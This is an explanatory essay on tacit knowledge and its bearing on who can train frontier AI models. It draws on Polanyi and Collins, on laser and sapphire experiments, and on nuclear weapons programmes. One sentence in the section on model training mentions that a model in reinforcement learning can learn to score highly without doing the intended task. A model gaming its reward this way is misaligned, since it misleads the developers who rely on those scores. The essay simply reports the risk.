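# Tacit knowledge and the training of large AI models

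## What tacit knowledge is and what training a large model involves

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on by personal contact but have not put, and perhaps cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Its opposite is codified, or explicit, knowledge, which people have put into text, formulas, code or drawings so that others can use it without meeting them. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. From the 1970s, sociologists of science used it to explain why scientists who had the right equipment and had read the right papers still could not make other people's experiments work. Their best-known cases are laser building, precision measurement and the design of nuclear weapons.

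The same question now arises for large AI models. The companies that train them publish some of their methods and keep others secret, and some of what their engineers do may never be written down. If the skill spreads only from person to person, few groups can train a frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability at the time), and their number will grow slowly. If people can write most of it down or build it into software, money and chips are the main limits on who can train one. A government that wanted to negotiate an agreement on AI would need to know which is true.

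### Polanyi's observation

Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) has the slogan that most people remember: "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), began with cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to keep upright but cannot say how, and may even ride perfectly well with a wholly mistaken theory of balance. Similarly, you can recognise a friend at a glance, though any description you could give would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had witnesses build up a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture served only as one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the list until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher.

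Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. In his account, instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and what the pupil discovers in doing so is the part the teacher could not say. He also thought experts describe their own skills poorly because they rely on the details while attending to the whole. If they turn their attention to the details, their performance fails, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

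Polanyi's slogan is ambiguous, as the sociologist Harry Collins pointed out in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The dictionary defines "tacit" as unspoken, but Polanyi used it for knowledge that nobody can put into words. This distinction comes up throughout the subject, and it matters in practice because know-how that people simply haven't shared could be on the internet tomorrow.

### Collins's five kinds

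Collins studied how an ability moves from one group to another, whereas Polanyi was concerned with the personal judgement of the discoverer. In an interview, Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), Collins recalled that he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee told him that it was the subject of his study of how laboratories learned to build a new laser. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) concerns a measurement that Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat. It defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. The definition therefore covers both knowledge that cannot be put into such forms and knowledge that simply has not been. Collins then distinguishes five kinds of knowledge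 that a visit to another laboratory can supply when its papers do not.

Concealed knowledge is the simplest kind of tacit knowledge. Someone could write it down but chooses not to or doesn't have room. For example, a restaurant might give a magazine its recipe but leave out one spice.

Mismatched salience occurs when an expert does not know what a learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask, even if the expert has no wish to hide anything. For example, a host might give a guest careful directions to the house but forget to mention that the front door sticks, so the guest thinks it is locked. Being thorough does not solve the problem, because countless things might matter in a new and difficult experiment, and the expert has to guess which of them the learner already knows.

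Ostensive knowledge is know-how that people can show or point to but cannot adequately describe. For example, a greengrocer can teach you how a ripe pear feels by handing you one, but not by writing a description of it.

An expert has unrecognised knowledge when they do something that affects the result without realising that it does. Suppose a baker always leaves the dough on the shelf above the boiler because there is room there, and the warmth makes the bread rise. The baker's written recipe will not mention the shelf, but an apprentice in the same kitchen will learn to use it without either of them noticing.

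The last kind is uncognised knowledge, an ability that people exercise without knowing how they do it. Collins's example is speaking one's native language. English speakers say "a big red bus" and notice that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule. Collins leaves open whether science will one day explain all such abilities. For now, people acquire them through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

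These differences determine how know-how can leave the group that has it. A secret can leak in a single email that names the missing spice, and a rival who has never met the cook can use it. A learner can overcome mismatched salience by asking questions, after failing often enough to know what to ask. Passing on ostensive knowledge takes a sample or a demonstration. Nobody knows to write down an unrecognised habit, so a thief could copy every file in the bakery and still bake flat bread. To get the habit, a rival must hire someone who has worked in that kitchen or find out independently that warmth matters.

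Collins warns against inferring that know-how must be tacit because it travels with people. A skill passed on through a book or some other intermediary is certainly explicit, but close contact speeds up the learning of explicit knowledge too. So when a laboratory hires an engineer from a rival and soon afterwards succeeds, the engineer may have brought knowledge that can't be written down, or may just have helped colleagues learn more quickly what they could have read.

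Some philosophers doubt that unrecognised tacit knowledge is knowledge at all. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) discusses laser builders who copied a design with short electrical leads and so got the length right without knowing that it mattered. To Thornton, this looks like a feature of the copying rather than anyone's knowledge. Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. This view seems good enough for counting who can do a piece of work, since people's results differ whether or not we call the difference knowledge.

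Tacit knowledge need not stay tacit, and Collins lists four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. First, people visit and talk to one another, which brings out secrets, mismatched salience and things that need showing. Second, the science improves, and somebody discovers why the shelf above the boiler works and writes down a temperature. Third, a skill can spread while it is still tacit, as more people pick it up from one another. Fourth, engineers may package the whole procedure in a device that works at the turn of a key, so the user never needs the skill.

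### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In the 2010 book Collins sorted tacit knowledge again, this time by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of relations between people, who may keep secrets or misjudge what others know. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing on a bicycle (to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α), but no rider can calculate fast enough to use it, though a machine could. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. An example is knowing how close to walk to a stranger in the street, since the right distance varies from place to place and no list of rules covers it.

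The two schemes fit together fairly well. Four of the five earlier kinds (concealed, mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised) fall under relational knowledge. Collins adds another kind to that category, using the example of an old warehouseman who can find any part in the store. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but it may be cheaper to ask him. The fifth kind, uncognised knowledge, has no single place in the later scheme. It seems most sensible to put bodily skills such as balancing under somatic knowledge and speaking a language under collective knowledge.

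The relational class matters most for laboratory work. Collins argues that people can make any one piece of relational knowledge explicit, but not all of it at once, because there will always be new secrets, new misunderstandings and habits whose importance nobody has yet noticed. A field can therefore write down a great deal every year and still have tacit knowledge in its newest work.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects to Collins's classification of secrets as tacit knowledge, because a secret is explicit to the person who keeps it and everyone else is simply ignorant of it. Collins's defence is that an outsider has to learn a secret in the same way as the other kinds of tacit knowledge, by spending time with those who know. Taber also rejects the idea that a society can hold knowledge beyond what its members hold, and Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective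 Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that an account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without that idea. Collins held in 2010 that no foreseeable machine could acquire collective knowledge, and gave fluent language as a leading example. Language models have since become fluent by training largely on text, which counts against the claim, at least for language.

### How a large language model is made

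A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that start out random. Training is the adjustment of these numbers until the predictions are good, and a training run is one continuous process of adjustment.

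The loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and certainty gives zero. Over N tokens the loss is the average:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The computer takes the text in batches. A batch is the amount of text that it processes before it changes the parameters once. For each batch it calculates the gradient g, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. It then moves the parameters θ a small step the other way:

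θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, engineers use methods that also rescale the step for each parameter. If the learning rate is too high, the loss fluctuates, or rises sharply and never comes back down. If it is too low, the run makes little progress in weeks of computing. A run over 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million takes a million steps. Every so often the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and anything else it needs to resume from that point.

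The work begins with data, well before the long training run. Teams gather web pages, computer code, books and papers, strip out menus and advertisements, and remove duplicates. They use simple rules to discard pages that consist mostly of symbols or repeated lines, and often use a small model to score the rest for quality. They then decide how much code to include relative to prose, how much of each language to include, and what order to put the material in. Some teams save their best material for the end. Companies seldom publish these choices in detail.

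No theory gives the right filter or the right mixture, so teams test their choices in proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict what will work in a large one. The computation a run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs about a ten-thousandth as much. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, lists "Every big model starts with a small ablation" early in its contents. An ablation is a comparison in which the team changes one part of the design and sees what happens. The headings after it cover choosing a baseline, changing it without taking on too much risk, and estimating the resources all the comparisons will need. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large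 one, or harm it, so teams often train models of several sizes and extend the trend, though the trend may not hold.

Proxy runs also help a team choose hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before or during training, as opposed to the parameters that the model learns. They include the batch size, the number and width of the model's layers, and the learning rate, which usually rises briefly and then declines over the rest of the run. A team cannot settle each one separately because they interact. For example, a larger batch often allows a higher learning rate, while a wider model may need a lower one.

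The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, often on thousands of chips for weeks. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it, sometimes splitting the arithmetic of a single layer between several chips (tensor parallelism). When chips or cables fail, the run restarts from the last checkpoint. People also watch the loss, which should fall steeply at first and then very slowly. Occasionally it spikes. A spike may go away by itself or may be the start of a collapse, so someone has to decide whether to wait, lower the learning rate, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that seem to have caused the spike.

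A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, so engineers train it further to make it a useful assistant. They first train it on examples of good answers. They may then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from the second model, or from a check such as whether a program passes its tests. Engineers need to design the scoring system carefully, because a model can learn to get high scores without doing the intended task.

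Published accounts make training a large model look neater than it is. According to Hugging Face's guide, research reports show only what worked and omit the loss spikes, the late-night debugging of data loading, and a subtle bug in tensor parallelism. In the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, who co-wrote the guide, adds that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both accounts come from the same team, so they are not independent evidence. But that team later wrote down much of the missing material, so that part of the know-how is relational tacit knowledge, the kind its owners can publish if they take the trouble.

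It is still unclear which of the skills used in a training run people could not write down even with a serious effort, or how anyone could measure a skill that the people who have it cannot fully describe. Both answers matter for estimating how many people can do this work and how quickly others could learn it.

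## How laser and sapphire experiments spread between laboratories

Researchers can look for a skill that people cannot fully describe by following a single piece of apparatus as it spreads and asking each group how it learned to make the apparatus work. Collins (1974) did this for a new type of laser in *The TEA Set*, and again in the late 1990s for a measurement on sapphire crystals.

### The TEA laser

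A gas laser gives more power at higher gas pressure. But above about a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, an electric discharge through gas usually collapses into an arc, and the discharge has to spread evenly for the laser to work. Scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, prevented arcs by using pulses too short for one to form. They also sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. They called the device the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had one running early in 1968, but it stayed classified until 1970. At that time, nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere.

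Equipment for the laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Money and equipment therefore do not explain why others found the laser so hard to copy.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. To catch any he might have missed, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up three, four and one of the seven laboratories respectively, and no new ones. He interviewed members of all seven at length and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique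 had reached Britain.

The laser suited this kind of study because nobody could dispute whether one worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Papers citing the first article were coming out at about thirteen a quarter, but the early ones mainly served to claim priority. A member of Origin told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

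The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins counted twelve such transfers. In four of them someone had spent a longer period at the source laboratory, for example as a visiting fellow or a student on placement. After a visit, people often went home, built the laser, found that it did not work, and had to call or visit again.

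This happened partly because the people they were visiting did not fully understand the laser either. One of its developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group that entered the field late built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to run, did not know why, and gave up. Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* retells the case of a scientist who had built one working laser but ran into unexpected trouble when he tried to make a second.

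The wiring caused one of the most common failures. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they are. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode, which made the lead too long. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed a very sudden pulse. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as their hosts had done. Some of them got a short lead this way without knowing that it mattered.

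In another case, a laboratory tried to be too precise. One version of the laser had electrodes with a special curved profile. The laboratory that developed it gave out the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. The equations were correct but did not specify how closely the electrodes had to match the curve.

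### Secrecy and the shape of the network

Nearly everyone told Collins that their laboratory was open to visitors, and nobody reported being refused a visit. But when he pressed them on technical details, some admitted that they answered any question a visitor asked but deliberately volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what mattered left without learning it. One scientist described this as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Others showed visitors only part of the equipment.

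In Collins's diagram of the transfers between laboratories, the British part formed a star around a government defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon. Most of the other British laboratories had learned from Grimbledon and hardly at all from one another, though a Scottish university had learned from American scientists instead. Many did not know that the others were working on the same problem, but that was not the main reason they learned so little from each other, since Grimbledon could have given any of them a full list. Collins himself told some laboratories about the others, and once deliberately passed on news of useful progress, but nobody got in touch.

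His main explanation was that the universities were competing and feared a richer rival would take their ideas and get ahead. Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to lose by helping, although it eventually found the stream of enquiries a burden. Personal ties also mattered. All but one of the twelve transfers involved some earlier connection or acquaintance, and in one, the scientist who got help had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked at the other laboratory. The exception began with a letter to a stranger, and at first it seemed as though that contact might fail.

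### The sapphire measurements

The later study concerns how long a crystal rings. The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly the vibrations of an object die away. If the object vibrates f times a second and the size of the vibrations halves in t seconds, then

Q = π f t / ln 2 ≈ 4.5 f t

Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, which would add less noise to the signal. Sapphire looked like the best material. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for it of up to 4×10⁸. The group's small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that Q their vibrations took about 37 minutes to halve. (Collins writes of ringing that lasts tens of years, apparently because he took Q to be a number of seconds.) Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but until the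 summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 5×10⁷, at which the vibrations halve in less than five minutes.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a single loop of thread or wire and clamps the ends of the loop above it. The crystal goes into a vacuum chamber, an electric field sets it ringing, and a laser tracks the vibrations as they fade. The thread, the clamp and any remaining air take energy from the crystal, so almost every mistake makes the measured Q too low. A high reading is therefore good evidence of success unless someone is cheating, much as a smoking wall was for the laser.

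In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, came to Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different suspensions, but never measured a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West.

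They then got a similar result with sapphire grown in America. This mattered because some Western scientists had suspected that the Russians had better crystals, perhaps developed for cruise missile guidance systems. Later, a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford, again on American sapphire, with no Russian present.

Collins classified each thing the Glasgow group had learned from Checkhov under one or more of his five kinds of tacit knowledge.

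| Part of the method | What Glasgow learned to do | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Halve the two and a half hours of pumping before each trial run, and save the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Length of suspension | Hang the crystal on as short a loop as possible, instead of one as long as a real detector would need | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
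| Clamp | Keep making tiny adjustments | Ostensive |
| Thread | Use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease | Put a very thin film of animal fat between thread and crystal | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

The first two items mostly saved time, which matters when success takes dozens of attempts. A thread draws energy from the crystal if one of its frequencies is close to the crystal's. The frequencies of a short thread are further apart, so a match is less likely and fewer attempts are wasted. Neither trick is hard to describe, but an author would be unlikely to think of reporting the vacuum used in trial runs.

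The grease is the best example of something people have to see. The crystal wobbles if there is too much, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. Checkhov smeared lard on a thicker thread, wiped most of it off, and used that thread to hang the crystal, leaving a faint ring of grease on the crystal. He then rehung it from the fine silk, which sat in the ring. One of the Glasgow physicists could tell roughly from the look of the ring whether there was enough grease, but could not give an amount. Checkhov's quicker method was to run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted this method and found that only some people's skin had the right grease, so they recorded in their notebook whose they had used.

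Much of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, recommended a film of fat, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short loop, though readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. The principle of the clamp was in print too. But readers could not learn from the page how much each of these details mattered or how much care it needed.

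The Glasgow team leader thought the most important lesson was patience. Before the visits, the group would have accepted a value of Q if several runs in a morning agreed. Checkhov would keep changing small things for days before he believed it. The need for such patience in the measurement can be stated in a sentence, and Collins suggested that scientists do so by reporting how many attempts a result took. He found no sign that the fifth kind of knowledge, uncognised knowledge, had passed between the two groups, since they already shared the general habits of experimental physics.

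### Why trust mattered

Someone who fails to copy an experiment has to decide whether to carry on, because the apparatus may need more work or the original result may be wrong. A physicist told Collins that his laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers for staff projects, and that lining one up took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing that such lasers work. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where someone who expected to learn in one minute would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that nobody can ride one.

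Before the exchanges, Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Moscow figures. Kip Thorne, a leading theorist at Caltech, strongly supported Braginsky, but an eminent American experimenter had publicly disputed an earlier result from Braginsky's group on another subject. The Glasgow group came to believe the figures after a few days in Moscow, without seeing a high-Q measurement there, and still believed them after months of failure and the mix-up over the crystal. Collins points out that a similar run of events would have come close to disproving a claim about the paranormal.

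The team had reason for its confidence, however. Its leader said that small changes Checkhov suggested improved the reading, and that changes he warned against made it worse. These correct predictions about the team's own apparatus were good evidence that he knew what he was doing, but weaker evidence that sapphire has a Q of 4×10⁸. The team could have spent another year on a false result.

Trust can be tested this way only if people agree on what counts as success. Collins had learned this in 1972, when he tried to extend his laser study to the detection of gravitational waves. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected them, and others were arguing about whether he had. If a second detector picked up nothing, it could mean that Weber was wrong or that the second detector was no good, and repeating the experiment could not settle which. The TEA laser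 and the sapphire crystal avoided this problem.

People may need very few words to describe a method they trust and use often. Willems and Busby (2003), in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, described measurements at Caltech on two 40-kilogram sapphire cylinders. They hung the cylinders on loops of metal wire that were "mechanically polished and greased with lard", and measured a Q of at least 2×10⁸ in both. They did not say how much lard they used, but their colleagues may not have needed to know, or may have already seen someone do it.

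### How far the evidence goes

Both studies are small. The laser study covers seven British laboratories and twelve transfers, and the sapphire study follows one technique from one group to another. Collins also said that he had picked a field likely to illustrate his argument, one so new that nobody could have learned its skills as a student.

He may also have missed a laboratory that built the laser from papers without speaking to anyone. Asking people for names would not find such a laboratory, and his three other checks found only three, four and one of the seven laboratories he already knew about. If the checks were independent, and an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the rest, all three would have missed it about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21). So it is likely, but far from certain, that no such laboratory existed.

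Secrecy is a bigger problem. Scientists deliberately left things out of the early articles, and hosts held things back, so the failure of people who had only the articles does not show that anything was impossible to write down. Collins counts secrets as tacit knowledge, which makes his conclusion true by definition in some of these cases. Lynch (2013) argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that secrets and similar knowledge show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is.

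A fairer test would use the fullest possible written instructions. Collins came across such a case as he was finishing the laser study. An unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. Even with this detail, researchers at an American university who set out to build a laser from the article first telephoned its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the researchers decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work.

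The best evidence that secrecy was not the only obstacle comes from go-betweens. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. If the problem had been a few missing facts, someone with complete notes should have been able to supply them. Collins had only two such cases, both second-hand, but researchers could look for the same pattern in other fields.

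People can also acquire a skill without contact, by reinventing it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced type of TEA laser, although the simpler type does not seem to have occurred to them. In July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian sapphire result, using tungsten wire. An American group had also measured a high Q in glass by a different method. It therefore seems safer to conclude that contact saves time than that it is necessary. It may not have saved much in the sapphire case, since the Australians succeeded almost as soon as Glasgow did.

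It is also hard to say how contact between the laboratories helped. Checkhov brought crystals and silk thread as well as skill, and his visits gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep going. The group also had another year of practice between the first exchange and their success. Nobody separated these factors by comparing a group that got the thread and encouragement with one that also got the visitor.

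Even so, the two studies suggest signs of tacit knowledge to look for in any field. Tacit knowledge is a likely explanation if competent groups with the right equipment and good documents keep failing, while groups that have spent time with a successful team succeed. A map of who learned from whom should then look like one or more stars, with lines running out from groups that already have the skill. The star pattern is the weakest sign, because secrecy and rivalry can also produce it, as they did around Grimbledon. The case is much stronger if the documents were an honest attempt to explain everything, if everyone agrees on what counts as success, and if people who have the notes but have never done the work cannot teach it.

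## What nuclear weapons and centrifuge programmes show

Small groups built the laser and made the sapphire measurements. Training a large model takes far more people, money and equipment, so large government programmes may be a closer comparison. Researchers have looked for tacit knowledge in two of them: the design of nuclear weapons, and the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. The findings seem to conflict. Weapons designers described a skill they could not write down, while small teams in many countries built centrifuges with little outside help.

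### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that widely copied explicit knowledge will survive anything short of a catastrophe, but a skill that passes only from person to person can die out if people stop practising it and nobody learns it from them.

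If weapons design depends on a tacit skill, and everyone stopped designing weapons for about two generations, the skill might vanish even though the documents survived. People could build the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent part of the work. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint by reinventing it, though nobody can be sure that they do it as their ancestors did. Any tacit skill that people stopped using, including the tacit part of AI training, might likewise be lost and have to be reinvented.

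MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the wartime project that built the first bombs. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

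Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, and some from an unwelcome discovery about how plutonium behaves. But the main reason was that the physicists had underestimated the engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this does not show the engineering knowledge was tacit. The physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had.

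### What the designers said about judgement

The interviews are more direct evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, almost all of them American, about how they worked. By then, designers used computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines to simulate an explosion. The designers said the programs left out some of the physics and relied on approximations. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

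Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served to check the models rather than a particular weapon. Even then the designers learned less than they wanted, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments almost at once and several models could account for the same overall result.

Designers used "judgement" to mean a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes would matter. One had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working beside older ones and taking their simulations to people who had seen many tests. Interviewees said a newcomer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

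Dennis gave similar figures in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for a CIA journal. According to the article, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with full judgement. The figure of 50 is rough. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and 80 at the peak, around 1976, while another put the late-1980s total at about 70. Nobody had a formal test for judgement, so each count depended on whom the speaker considered good.

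The designers also had a reason to stress judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and if people could learn judgement only through tests, that was a good argument against a ban. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied that judgement mattered.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons. Competition and military demands had pushed these designs close to the point where a small error would make them fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a simpler, heavier weapon leaves more room for error, and that judgement may matter less for such a weapon.

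### Programmes that began with someone else's design

If documents were enough, a country with a full description of a working bomb should have been able to build one quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the histories of the early programmes.

| Country | Work began | First test | Designers with experience of an earlier bomb | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
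| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a diagram and a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy. They had begun their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

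The team may have repeated some of them because it could not be sure that a spy's papers were right, not because it lacked skill. The papers did help. The team knew what had worked, so it could follow fewer lines of research at once than the Americans had.

Besides papers, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped to write a manual from memory. The British hoped that this would spare them most of the work. But the scientists had not taken part in everything at Los Alamos, and they could know what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it.

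In 1944 planners expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team also changed the design twice, the first time because of a safety concern, so the British bomb was not quite the copy they had set out to make.

The American government founded the Livermore laboratory in California in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its early record seems at first to be the best evidence that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. Livermore's staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

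Dennis takes this as a sign of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, even though most of those countries had no experienced designer. Livermore therefore seems more likely to have failed because it was ambitious and could risk failure, since it could draw on the national stock of bomb material, which other countries had to make for themselves.

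The dates in the table are weak evidence too. Britain had experienced people and took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none but gave the work enormous resources. Each country had to produce its own bomb material, so nobody can tell from the dates how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s to try to separate design from material production. Three of the four countries that later moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may have mattered less at that step.

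All the programmes, however, employed large staffs to solve practical problems that earlier teams had already solved, and having a diagram did not remove that work. American officials said that Pakistan later received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it. Bombs differ from the laser, though, because the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without hiring anyone who had designed one. A government can therefore work out for itself what it cannot learn from others, if it is willing to spend years and employ thousands of people.

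### How much a lack of skill slows a programme

Dennis's claim is therefore more modest than the word "uninvent" suggests. He thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. He calls the missing skill a "show slower" instead of a show stopper. He thinks the delay still matters because it gives other governments time to notice the programme and try diplomacy or economic pressure.

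MacKenzie and Spinardi had qualified their own conclusion in much the same way. A later team would know that the bomb was possible, which the first team did not. It could hire people with related skills from nuclear power stations or conventional weapons work. It might also settle for a much cruder weapon than any government had wanted, and nobody knew how much skill that would take.

For these reasons they did not think that lost skill alone could keep the world free of nuclear weapons. Governments would also have to control the bomb material and come to believe they were safer without the weapons. They compared tacit knowledge to friction because rebuilding an arsenal after a long halt would take so much effort that inspectors and intelligence agencies might detect it in time.

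In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) develops this into a broader idea of "unmaking" a weapons complex. He treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a process that also includes dismantling institutions, dispersing materials and expertise, and changing what the weapons mean to people. It would be hard to separate the effect of the lost skill from the effects of these other changes.

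### Coordination as a skill

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, has criticised the uninvention argument for the attention it gives to designers. The skill needed to make a weapon is spread over many specialist groups, none of which understands the whole. Getting these groups to work together is itself a tacit skill, which Sims calls transactional knowledge. For example, an engineer may not understand a physicist's simulation, but knows which of its results to question and whom to ask.

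Nuclear weapons contain thousands of parts, and MacKenzie and Spinardi learned from their interviews that some get nicked or scratched in the factory. Throwing them all away would have cost too much, so the factories sent reports on damaged parts to the laboratories, where designers judged whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. Production therefore depended on both the factory workers who could make the parts and the designers who could judge whether a damaged one was usable.

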